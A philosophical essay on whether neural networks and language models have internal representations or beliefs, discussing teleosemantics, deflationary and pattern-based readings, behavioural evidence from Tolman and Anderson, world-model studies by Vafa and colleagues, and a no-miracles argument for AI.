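Information does not determine a state's content, either. If only the dogs are fluffy, as in the earlier example, the state carries as much information about fluffiness as about dogs, 0.53 bits. It carries more, a full bit, about whether a photograph turns the state on. So if each state represented whatever it carried the most information about, no state would ever be in error.

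Harding adds that a single activation vector has no mutual information with anything, because a quantity with one fixed value has no uncertainty to reduce. When researchers say that a particular activation carries the information that there is a dog, they rely on a pattern across many inputs and on some way of decoding it.

### Error and task

In 50 of the photographs, the state is on although there is no dog. Harding wants a theory to allow that the state may misrepresent these photographs, because researchers often want to explain a network's failures, as in the case of "waltzes". On her account, a representation is incorrect if it leads the rest of the network, working as usual, to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. This usually, but not always, makes the output worse.

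Yetman leaves this criterion out, arguing that accuracy does not explain success and inaccuracy does not explain failure. A driver who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Another driver, whose map is right about the highways but wrong about every other street, will do well by keeping to the highways. The outcome depends on how the system uses the representation as well as on whether the representation is accurate.

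These examples are convincing against a theory that ties representation to success, but Harding requires only that error be possible. The highway map even supports her, since it can be wrong about the side streets only if it represents them. Her criterion is also worth keeping in practice, because a researcher who cannot say what would count as a state being wrong about dogs has not yet distinguished representing dogs from turning on for some photographs.

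Harding and Yetman also disagree about whether a claim of representation is relative to a task. Harding thinks it is. On this view, a pattern of activations might represent a property with respect to judging whether sentences are grammatical, and a researcher would have to ask separately whether it does so with respect to translation. Yetman objects that this makes representations explain too little. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they could get between any other two places in the city. If the map represented the streets only relative to one trip, each trip would need its own explanation.

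Yetman is right about what a good explanation would look like, but experiments produce claims of Harding's kind. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, whether a network encodes a feature as a direction can depend on the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. A researcher who has studied one task can reasonably propose that the network uses the same state for other tasks, but that further hypothesis needs its own evidence.

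### Content and selection

Teleosemantic theories try to explain why the 50 photographs are errors by looking at the state's history. They borrow the biological idea of function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive. Ruth Millikan (1984) and Fred Dretske (1988) explained representation in a similar way. For Dretske, a state represents dogs if it came to control behaviour because it indicated dogs. Millikan put more weight on the parts of the system that use the state. For her, the state's content is the condition that must hold for those parts to do their job in the way that explains why they exist.

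In earlier work, Dretske used a much stricter notion of information than Harding or Yetman. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that for him a state carries the information that there is a dog only if, given certain background conditions, it guarantees that there is one. The state in the example makes a dog only 90% likely, so it would not qualify. Dretske allowed for error by applying this standard at the end of a learning period. A state that was perfectly reliable at that point could later turn on for a rug, misrepresenting it as a dog.

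Shea combines several of these ideas. On his view, representations are internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in internal processes, and these relations and processes both serve some task or function. He thinks stabilising processes can explain why such systems arise. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, lists three of these processes from Shea's work: natural selection, contributing to a system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. Each helps determine which of a system's dispositions last, and the outcomes that made a disposition last count as success.

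A standard example is the frog, which snaps at small black things that fly past, most of which are flies. Williams, following Shea, says that frogs kept this disposition because the things they caught were nutritious, not because they were small and black. So a frog that catches a pellet has failed, even though it responded to the pellet just as it responds to flies. By the same reasoning, the state's responses to the 50 photographs could be errors. If training kept the state because it correlated with dogs, it is wrong when it turns on for anything else.

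The exploitable relation can be a correlation, as in the dog example, or a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world. A map corresponds to a city in this way. Williams warns that structural correspondences are very easy to find, because one can map almost any structure onto almost any other given enough freedom in matching their items. He therefore asks two further questions about each correspondence.

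The first question is whether the system's processing is sensitive to the internal relations. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to line up with something in the environment, but no process in the brain responds to those shades. The second question is whether the system's success depends on the correspondence. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used those internal distances, its success at catching flies would not depend on the asteroids.

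### Whether training is the right kind of selection

Networks do not reproduce, so if they have functions, the obvious source is training. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the way language models are trained satisfies the teleosemantic condition. Training works by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error. If a state's correlation with dogs helps reduce the error, that correlation partly explains why the weights producing the state end up as they do. This is close to Shea's learning from feedback.

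In some ways, functions are easier to assign to networks than to animals. Harding notes that engineers write down the objective a network is trained to meet, while biologists have to work out what natural selection favoured. But she also describes some complications. Most current language models go through at least two stages of training with different objectives. Models can also pick up a task from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights, and it is unclear whether this stabilises anything. Developers also drop whole models that are less successful, and this selection is another possible source of functions.

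*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), is more doubtful. It notes that most theories give natural selection the most important role, and that training may not be genuine learning, or may not be the kind of learning that can give a state a representational function. The abstract does not say what training would lack. Without an answer, the case for counting gradient descent as such learning seems stronger, at least on theories like Shea's that already accept learning from feedback.

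Even so, a state does not have a function just because it is in a trained network. Training may have produced it only as a side effect of something else that reduced the error, as evolution produced the noise of the heart. A researcher who relies on a selection-based theory has to show that the state's relation to latitude, for example, helped make it useful during training. Studying the finished network may suggest this, but it does not directly show why training kept the state.

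### Text or the world

Llama-2 learned from text and has had no direct contact with the places it describes. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this problem with a story about two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering one speaker in place of the other. Its replies may seem sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller thought that a model trained only on text was in the same position.

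One reply is that the octopus is indirectly connected to coconuts, because its internal states correlate with the word "coconut" and people use the word when coconuts are nearby. Williams sees a serious difficulty, because people often talk about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, which makes a word poor evidence that the thing is nearby. Structural correspondence looks more promising, since text can preserve the relations between things even when the things are absent. In 2021, for example, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found a modest correspondence between the activations that colour words produce in three language models and the arrangement of colours in a standard model of human colour perception.

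Text has its own structure, which partly mirrors the world's. People use "violet" and "purple" in similar contexts because the colours are similar. A model might exploit only the pattern of word use, in which case the match between its internal states and the colours would be a side effect. Barenholtz's result with static word vectors raises the same possibility for places.

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news has hardly spread and most people still write "Warsaw". A model trained before the change also answers "Warsaw". This answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict the next word. The model's internal states are the same under both descriptions of its task, so inspecting its activations more closely would not settle which description is correct.

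On a selection-based theory, whether an internal state represents something depends on training. During pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict text, and every adjustment depends on which word actually came next. Williams concludes that this stage stabilises a disposition to produce likely continuations, whether or not they are true. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible case in which a model predicts its training text best by using a simpler but inaccurate picture of the world. That picture would still be doing what training shaped it to do.

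*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argues that a system's goal does not by itself show how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things, partly because it helps them survive. A model could likewise represent geography because this helps it predict what people write. Williams also thinks that correspondence with the real world could in principle explain a model's success at text-only tasks, but he leaves open the empirical question of whether it does.

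This is a good answer to the claim that models trained on text cannot represent the world. To show that a particular model does, a researcher would need evidence that the match with the world explains its success better than the match with the text does. The two are hard to separate when the text is accurate. Many models are later fine-tuned using people's ratings of their answers, and this may also matter. If the raters reward answers for being true, facts about the world shape the model more directly, although only through what the raters believe.

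The ESPP abstract sets out three ways in which philosophers could respond to all this:

- Apply the best existing theories of representation to networks unchanged. The abstract considers this unpromising, because networks lack direct causal links with the world and have not undergone natural selection.
- Adjust those theories to allow for links that pass through human writing and for selection by training. This is plausible, but someone would have to show that the states of the world, and not just people's representations of them, explain why training favoured a given state.
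- Develop a substantially different theory for artificial networks. This might turn out to be the adjusted theory under another name. If it were really different, it might also undermine the use of methods from cognitive science to study networks.

The abstract suggests that if the adjusted theories fail, AI systems would represent only how certain groups of people represent the world. A state that represented where people say places are could still guide answers about geography, and researchers could still locate and alter it. But they would have to describe its errors as mistakes about what people say rather than about where places are.

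Some philosophers ask what a whole model represents to the people who use it, as one might ask of a climate model. *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, by Ruyant, argues that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers constructed, rather than the world directly. Duede thinks deep learning models represent their targets, but only in a highly idealised way, so there is no general reason to expect individual units or layers to correspond to parts of the target. A model could therefore represent the weather well for a forecaster even if no single state inside it represented rain.

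### Realist, deflationary and pattern-based readings

Two researchers could agree on all the evidence about Llama-2 and still mean different things when they say that one of its internal states represents latitude. Shea's theory suggests a realist reading, in which the state represents latitude whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so. On this reading, the claim is true because of the state's relation to latitude, its role in the model and its history, and a researcher who said it represents longitude would be mistaken.

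Frances Egan has defended a deflationary view of content in cognitive science. She accepts that internal vehicles exist and have causal roles, and that a computational theory describes the mathematical function they compute. The everyday content is a gloss that theorists add to show how computing that function helps the system in its usual surroundings. In the toy network described earlier, the mathematical description is 0.6 × the first activation + 0.8 × the third, and "latitude" is the gloss. The network would compute the same sum if its inputs were the names of racehorses, but theorists would not then call the result latitude.

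Egan's view differs from van Fraassen's agnosticism about unobservable things because she does not doubt that the internal state exists or that it does something. Her view also makes it less important to settle whether the state represents the world or what people write about it. "Where Oslo is" and "where people write that Oslo is" are two glosses on the same computation, and researchers may choose whichever helps more with their problem.

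Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals reliably predicts its behaviour. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that such patterns in behaviour are real when they allow a description shorter than a list of every detail. For example, "it answers like someone with a rough map" might sum up a long list of Llama-2's answers about places fairly well. The summary would get some answers wrong, and another interpreter might prefer a summary that gets different answers wrong. Dennett thought that there might then be no further fact about which was correct.

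His view does not require a separate internal state for each belief. He once described a chess program's designer who criticised a rival program by saying that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know when playing against the rival, but no part of that program stated such a rule. So on a pattern-based reading, finding no internal map would not refute the claim that a model has beliefs about where places are. For the same reason, predicting its answers well would not show that any particular direction represents latitude.

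| Reading | What makes "Llama-2 represents latitude" true | What a researcher could conclude from strong evidence of information and use |
|---|---|---|
| Realist (Shea) | The state's relation to latitude, its role in the model and its history | The state probably represents latitude, if training kept it for that reason |
| Deflationary (Egan) | The model computes a certain function, and "latitude" is a helpful gloss on it | The model computes and uses this function, and calling it latitude is useful here |
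| Pattern-based (Dennett) | Treating the model as having views about latitude predicts its behaviour economically | The evidence helps explain how the pattern arises, but the claim depends on behaviour |

Researchers sometimes move between these readings without noticing. They may offer evidence for the deflationary claim that a direction is useful for predicting and controlling what the model does, then discuss their results as though they had found what the model really represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take a pragmatic view of the related question of how to divide a network into parts. They think researchers should judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, since a network need not have one true set of parts. Someone can accept this and still be a realist about content, because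 a system can have real mechanisms at several levels.

Harding mentions an error theory, on which all explanations of language models that appeal to representations are false. One could still describe how a model manipulates numbers and which outputs it gives for which inputs, but none of its internal states would count as representations. She does not endorse this theory, and finds it compelling that current models do represent linguistic properties. But she notes that even a defender of an error theory would need an account of what representation is.

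### Why belief is a stronger claim

Some researchers claim to have found what a model believes. A belief requires more than a state that represents latitude or dogs, because a belief's content can be true or false and a believer relies on it together with other beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, a way for the model to mark sentences as true or false and use those marks to produce its output. They propose four requirements, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

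Accuracy requires that the state mostly mark true sentences as true, on subjects where the model should be reliable. Otherwise the supposed beliefs would not help explain why the model performs well. But a state can be accurate on a test set by tracking something other than truth. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes had been tested on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences containing "not" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

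Requiring coherence would rule out such a state. A coherent state that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, mark paraphrases the same way, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". If the state records degrees of confidence, these should roughly follow the laws of probability, so that 0.9 for a sentence goes with 0.1 for its negation. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the right answers. But coherence is not enough either, because properties other than truth are just as coherent. What most Westerners believe, for example, may also be fairly consistent.

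Uniformity requires that one method of decoding work across different subjects, which can fail even when a state carries information about each subject. Suppose a direction matches the truth for 90% of statements about cities but only 10% of statements about numbers, with equally many true and false statements in each group. It carries 0.53 bits about truth in both cases, since someone who knows which subject a statement is about can reverse the result for numbers. If one rule must cover both subjects, with equally many statements on each, agreement drops to 50% and the information to zero. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) found some signs of a similar problem, with the apparent direction of truth differing between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence against uniformity.

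Use requires that the state guide the model's output as a belief would. In an invented example, a buyer who wants to save money must choose between record players at $50 and $75. If an experimenter shifts the model's state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, the model should start recommending the $75 player as the cheaper one. Use is harder to test in general for beliefs than for grammatical features. A model that represents "people" as singular should go on to write "is", but what a false belief will make it write depends on its other beliefs and its goals. For example, honest and deceptive speakers both benefit from true beliefs but say different things.

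Herrmann and Levinstein say that Harding's misrepresentation criterion adds nothing here, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. Coherence and uniformity do add requirements, because a state can represent latitude without logical relations to other states, and it only has to work for places.

Herrmann and Levinstein also want the attribution of belief to be useful to researchers, so they would not count a state that played the role of belief if nobody could measure or interpret it. Their uniformity requirement is partly about usefulness, and they accept that whether a state meets it depends on the methods available. A realist may find this odd, since better instruments would then seem to give a model beliefs it lacked before. Herrmann and Levinstein could answer that they are setting a standard for when talk of belief is worthwhile, but that is a more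 modest aim than discovering whether a model believes anything.

Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that language models have representational states, but hold that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is making a mistake, but someone who only imagines it is not. They argue that because pre-training shapes a model's states to fit text, a model with no other training may represent the world in detail and still have no beliefs. Fine-tuning that rewards truthfulness could give it beliefs. If a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned successor both contained a state that met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements, Hofweber and colleagues could still say that only the successor had beliefs.

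## Evidence from behaviour alone

Long before anyone could read a network's activations, psychologists explained behaviour by positing ideas, images and maps inside people and animals. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought this explained nothing. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), he complained that psychologists "construct the ideas at will from the behavior to be explained". Nobody can observe the ideas independently, so a theorist can give them whatever properties would explain the behaviour.

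Suppose someone says that Llama-2 gives Oslo's latitude correctly because it represents where Oslo is. If their only evidence is the correct answer, they have just redescribed the answer, and Skinner's objection is sound. The objection is much weaker when the posited state also predicts behaviour not yet observed, or when another kind of evidence supports positing the same state. Aizawa thinks that Hodgkin and Huxley's work already refutes a blanket ban on inferring unobserved causes. But he admits that it leaves open which inferences from behaviour are acceptable, and Hodgkin and Huxley had electrical recordings as evidence.

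### From maze running to place cells

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats through a maze once a day. Some rats found food at the end every day, some never did, and a third group found none until day 11. A textbook illustration of the results, Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, shows the third group doing as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day. A single reward could hardly have taught them the whole maze, so they had apparently learned the layout during the first ten days but had no reason to use it until they found food. Ormrod (2008) explains that this counted against Edward Thorndike's law of effect, under which reward was critical to learning, and against the early behaviourists' practice of equating learning with a change in behaviour.

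This partly answers Skinner. The rats' behaviour on day 10 did not show what they had learned, so explaining their behaviour on day 12 requires something inside them that lasted in between. It need not be a map, because a rat that had memorised a series of turns (left, right, right, left) would also have improved as soon as it had a reason to hurry. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could start the rat somewhere new, where the memorised turns would be useless but a map would still help.

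In his 1948 article on cognitive maps, Tolman wrote that the brain works incoming impulses into "a tentative, cognitive-like map of the environment", which then determines what the animal does. Most psychologists and philosophers now read this as an early claim about mental representation. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman meant the map as a metaphor for the causes of behaviour that psychology can describe. Tolman hardly mentioned the maps in the remaining 12 years of his career, and he kept calling his theoretical models mere aids to thinking. He also used the maps to explain war and racism, which don't involve finding a way through a maze. In 1954, Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl already thought the maps were more metaphors than psychological descriptions.

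If Delmore is right, Tolman was closer to van Fraassen's agnosticism than to the realism that later writers credit him with. The maze results do not settle which attitude is better, because the expected runs are the same whether the rat has a map inside it or the map is only a useful diagram of its behaviour.

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, added brain recordings to the behavioural evidence. Rats with damage to the hippocampus are poor at mazes and slow to notice changes around them. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky suggested that such rats had lost a cognitive map, and cited Tolman. To look for the map, they implanted fine electrodes in 23 rats and recorded 76 units (cells, as far as the electrodes could separate them) while the animals moved about a platform of 24 by 36 centimetres. Eight units fired only or mostly when the rat was in a particular part of the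 platform and facing a particular way.

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky linked 21 of the other 68 units to movement, 14 to arousal or attention and two to the rat's expectations, and found no consistent trigger for the remaining 31. Even the clearest spatial unit fired only if someone was also holding the rat by the shoulders. It stopped responding when they switched off the lights, so it depended on sight, but they found no single visible object that drove it. With many of the spatial units, they also tried rotating the platform and silencing noisy equipment, but this mostly made no difference. They suspected that each cell used several cues and could do without any one of them.

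A map needs relations between places, so finding eight cells tuned to places does not establish that the rat has one. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky proposed that signals about the rat's movement would make the cells for one orientation activate the cells for the next, but they had not tested this and called their evidence preliminary. Their evidence still answers Skinner better than the maze experiments do, because the firing of those cells was not inferred from the behaviour that the map was meant to explain. Aizawa says that scientists routinely "coordinate" behavioural and single-cell evidence in this way, but that philosophers have no theory of how they do it.

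### Anderson's argument about format

Behaviour might show that a system represents something without showing how. In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether people who imagine an object use something like a picture or something like a list of statements. They disagreed about format, the way a vehicle encodes its content. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle the question, because a theorist can make up for a change of format by changing the process that uses the representation.

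In the best-known experiment on the subject, a 1971 study of mental rotation, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of solid figures and asked whether both showed the same object. When they did, the time people needed increased almost linearly with the angle between the figures, from about one second when the angles matched to more than four seconds for half a turn. One possible explanation is that people rotate a picture in their heads at a steady speed.

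In a simplified version of the result, people need one second plus another second for every 60 degrees of rotation. The mind could produce those times by turning a picture one degree every sixtieth of a second, or by keeping a list of the angles of the figure's parts and adding one degree to every entry at the same rate.

| Format | Process | Time for 60° | Time for 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Turn it one degree at a time | 2 s | 4 s |
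| List of angles | Add one degree at a time | 2 s | 4 s |
| Picture | Redraw it at the new angle in one step | Same as for 180° | Same as for 60° |
| List of angles | Add the whole difference in one step | Same as for 180° | Same as for 60° |

The times therefore count against the one-step processes in both formats, and they do not favour the picture over the list.

The general argument uses a translation, f, that turns each picture into a list without ever giving two different pictures the same list. Because nothing is lost, f⁻¹ can turn every list back into its picture. If T is the process that rotates a picture, then the matching process for lists is

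T′ = f T f⁻¹

which means turning the list back into a picture, rotating the picture, and turning the result into a list. It gives the right list every time, so the two theories agree about every answer. To make them agree about response times as well, a theorist has to add assumptions about how long T′ takes.

Anderson's argument applies directly to how Llama-2 represents places. A model could store each city's latitude and longitude, or its distances from three fixed landmarks. Either record determines where the city is (as long as the landmarks are not in a line), so the model could compute the same answers from either. The argument covers only rival hypotheses that keep all the same distinctions, so it does not cover the hypothesis that the model stores only each city's country. Two cities in the same country would then have the same entry, and no f⁻¹ could recover their separate locations.

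Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that Anderson had proved a theorem but it did not support his conclusions, and he listed five fallacies in the argument. One weakness is that if T′ actually works as the formula describes, by turning the list back into a picture and rotating it, then the supposed rival theory also contains a picture. A true rival would have to reach the same results without going through a picture, as adding degrees to a list does, and the theorem does not guarantee that a simple process of that kind exists.

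Zenon Pylyshyn also objected to Anderson, although he was a leading critic of mental pictures. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, if two programs always give the same output, only indirect evidence about their intermediate states can favour one of them. The paper reports that Pylyshyn considered the main evidence of this kind to be "relative complexity", or how much harder one input is to process than another. For example, a program that multiplies by repeated addition and one that looks up the product would give the same answers, but only the first would take longer to multiply by 900 than by 9.

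Behavioural data are better evidence for a representation if theorists cannot freely choose the processes that operate on it. Assuming that the mind updates a list one degree at a time just because the data require it does not explain the data. Neither does assuming that mental pictures must turn gradually, since a computer can redraw an image upside down without passing through the angles in between. Pylyshyn wanted theorists to justify such assumptions by what the mind's basic operations allow. *Modelling mental imagery in the ACT-R cognitive architecture* goes some way towards this by adding spatial operations to ACT-R, an existing general model of human thought. With the same operations, the model closely reproduces both mental rotation and the times people take to scan across an imagined scene. Fitting two tasks with one set of operations is better evidence than fitting one, but it does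 not rule out a list-based model that fits both.

Timing helps less with language models. A standard transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so the time per token does not show which questions are hard for it. Anderson thought physiological evidence might decide between formats where behaviour could not. Researchers who study networks have much more of the equivalent evidence.

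### Success on unseen inputs

Some critics doubt that language models have representations in any format, and think the models only retrieve memorised text. Emily Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a language model haphazardly stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data. Yetman points out that this could mean two things. It could mean only that models produce text using statistics about which words occur together, which describes their task and is compatible with any way of doing it. Or it could mean that they draw their outputs from a huge look-up table, which would be a rival to explanations that appeal to representations.

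No finite record of behaviour rules out a look-up table, because the table could contain the whole record. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that imitates his aunt's conversation using only stored replies. A table covering language in general is implausible because of its size. Even a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, while a model with a trillion weights has only 10¹² weights. This argument is weaker against a table that covers only the questions people actually ask, since most of those strings are nonsense. Asking questions that the model cannot have seen is therefore a more useful test than counting possible strings.

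Noam Chomsky used a similar argument against Skinner in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959). He observed that people constantly understand sentences that are new to them and do not match familiar ones in any simple way. He concluded that they must have internalised a grammar.

Yetman argues by elimination. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give 13 × 12, but a system with representations of numbers and a method for combining them can. So if a model does well on inputs unlike any in its training data, it is probably not using a look-up table, and the natural alternative is that it uses representations. Yetman's two main examples are Othello-GPT, a network that continued to make legal moves in board positions missing from its training data, and a study of colour by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick.

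Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a GPT model sixty examples of RGB colour codes paired with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum. (An RGB code gives the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, each from 0 to 255.) They then had the model name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. That is not impressive, even allowing for strict marking that counted "wine" as wrong when the expected answer was "dark red". However, this was an early model, and models have improved greatly since.

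The comparison with two other conditions is more interesting than the score. In one, Patel and Pavlick "rotated" the colours, changing which name went with which code but keeping the relations between colours the same. In a simplified example, the code for red now goes with "green", the code for green with "blue" and the code for blue with "red". Yellow lies between red and green, so its code should now go with "cyan", which lies between green and blue. Someone who understood how the colours were arranged could work this out from the examples, but someone who had memorised the usual names would get it wrong.

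| Condition | Right name among the top three |
|---|---|
| Usual names | 34% |
| Rotated names | 36% |
| Names paired with codes at random | about 13% |

The model did no worse with rotated names, though it should have if it had relied on memorised pairs. It did much worse with random pairs, which have no arrangement to find. The arrangement of the colours therefore explains most of its success in the rotated condition, and Yetman infers that the model had learned a representation of it.

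The case against an exact look-up table is strong, but the conclusion that the model has an internal representation is weaker, because elimination works only if the list of candidates is complete. This is van Fraassen's bad-lot objection. Yetman concedes that tests of this kind are suggestive rather than diagnostic. They also don't show where in the model the representation is, or whether it represents colours or how people use colour words.

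### Approximate retrieval

Critics can also drop the claim that retrieval is exact. Subbarao Kambhampati says language models do approximate retrieval, and Walid Saba compares them to fuzzy hash tables. A fuzzy hash table puts similar inputs in the same bucket and gives them similar outputs, so it can handle new inputs.

Yetman illustrates this with a toy translator that sorts English words by their pairs of neighbouring letters. It has stored "cat" with the French *chat* and "kitten" with *chaton*. The new word "kitty" shares the pairs *ki*, *it* and *tt* with "kitten" and none with "cat", so the translator outputs *chaton*, which is correct.

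Yetman rejects this as an alternative to representation. To sort a new word, the translator has to compare it with stored information about letter pairs, and that information plausibly counts as a representation. Yetman gives a similar answer to the writer Ted Chiang, who compared ChatGPT to a blurry copy of the text on the web. A model must compress text to predict it well, but it may do so by forming representations, so compression is no reason to deny that it has them.

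If fuzzy tables count as using representations, then success on new inputs shows only that a model represents something about its inputs. For example, "kitchen" shares three letter pairs with "kitten" (*ki*, *it* and *en*) and none with "cat", so the same translator will translate "kitchen" as *chaton* too. The translator may represent letter pairs, but nobody would say that it represents young cats. People who ask whether a model represents colour or space usually want to know much more than whether it represents something about its inputs.

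The mistake over "kitchen" is more informative than the success with "kitty", because the two hypotheses about the translator make different predictions about "kitchen". Behaviour can therefore provide evidence about content if researchers choose test cases where similar spelling and similar meaning do not coincide. The rotated colours are a test of this kind. Approximate retrieval of the usual pairs would favour the usual names, so a defender of retrieval would have to say that the model was retrieving something more abstract, such as how colours relate to one another, which would leave little difference between the two views.

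### Accurate prediction from an incoherent model

Good performance can also make a system look more coherent than it is. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. Almost every turn the models proposed was legal, so by the usual standards they seemed to have learned the street map.

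A legal next turn is an easy target, though. At an ordinary crossing a driver can often go left, right or straight on, so a model can propose legal turns without knowing which crossing it has reached. Vafa and colleagues used two more demanding tests:

- If two different routes lead to the same crossing, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- If two routes lead to different crossings, the model should allow continuations after one that it does not allow after the other, wherever the streets differ.

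A model with an accurate map would pass both tests every time. The model trained on the shortest routes between places passed the first test for only about one pair of routes in ten, and a model trained on random routes passed it for only about half. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that a model's routes implied. It contained streets at impossible angles and streets that passed over neighbouring ones.

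These faults hardly affected ordinary rides, but when Vafa and colleagues forced detours on about 1% of turns, the share of valid rides fell from nearly all to about two-thirds for the model trained on shortest routes. The share fell much less for models trained on random routes, presumably because their training data included more unusual positions.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in physics. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Then they trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces on the planets, to see how it would fill in the rest. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula they found to summarise the model's answers was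 complicated and bore no resemblance to Newton's, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

Both studies are good evidence against the claim that accurate prediction requires an accurate model of whatever produced the data, but weaker evidence that the networks represent nothing relevant. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately without knowing Newton's law of gravitation, and a network might likewise represent the shapes of orbits without representing force. The taxi models might represent some crossings well and others badly, like the map used by Yetman's driver, which is right only about the highways.

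Tolman's rat experiment suggests another reason for caution. An observer who judged the unrewarded rats by their running on day 10 would have concluded that they had not learned the maze. A system that performs poorly on a test may lack a representation, or it may have one that it does not use for that test. Vafa and colleagues can reply that a map that a model does not use when it gives directions does little to explain its directions. This reply works well if the claim is about what drives the model's behaviour on that task, as it is on Harding's account, but less well if the claim is that no such map exists anywhere in the network.

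### The no-miracles argument for AI

Some philosophers think that enough predictive success is a reason to believe that a system has accurate representations. They rely on an argument Hilary Putnam stated in 1975, that the many successful predictions of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel have adapted this "no-miracles argument" to AI systems that scientists use to make predictions. They replace "roughly true" with "accurately represents its target", because a network contains no sentences that could be true. They claim only that anyone who accepts the original argument should accept the AI version too, not that the original is sound.

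Philosophers of science care whether deep networks represent their targets because the dominant view, according to *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026), is that people can learn about the world from a model only if the model represents the world.

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel's main example is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. At a 2020 competition that compared predictions with laboratory measurements, its median error for protein backbones was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a typical atom, while the runner-up's was 2.8. AlphaFold2 learned mostly from a database of known structures, but instead of just matching a new sequence to a stored one, it forms a first hypothesis about which parts of the protein are close together and then refines it repeatedly. Rowbottom et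 al. argue that it could hardly be so accurate if its hypotheses regularly broke the rules of geometry.

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel argue that training explains why we have a successful system, but not why that system succeeds. Similarly, a tough qualifying competition explains why everyone in a tennis final plays well, but not what makes a particular finalist good. They add that AlphaFold2 would predict just as well if it had popped into existence fully formed. They are answering the objection that training explains the success, since engineers adjusted the network until it did well. That objection resembles van Fraassen's view of science, where only successful theories survive.

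That is surely right about its predictions, but it fits poorly with theories on which a representation's content depends on its history. On such a theory, a network identical to AlphaFold2 that appeared from nowhere would have no functions, so it would represent nothing, at least at first, even though it would succeed for exactly the same reasons as the real one.

The argument also needs numbers that nobody has. From the premise that accurate systems usually succeed and inaccurate ones rarely do, it does not follow that a successful system is probably accurate. If hardly any systems are accurate, most of the successes may come from the many inaccurate ones. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed in 2018 to deal with this by considering how often theories in a field succeed, which people can at least try to count. Applied to AI, let *h* be the chance that an accurate system succeeds,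 *l* the chance that an inaccurate one does, and *s* the share of all systems that succeed. Then

share of systems that are accurate = (s − l) ÷ (h − l)

share of successful systems that are accurate = h × (share that are accurate) ÷ s

The following figures are invented.

| Accurate systems succeed (h) | Inaccurate systems succeed (l) | All systems succeed (s) | Successful systems that are accurate |
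|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 30% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 12% | 19% |
| 90% | 25% | 30% | 23% |

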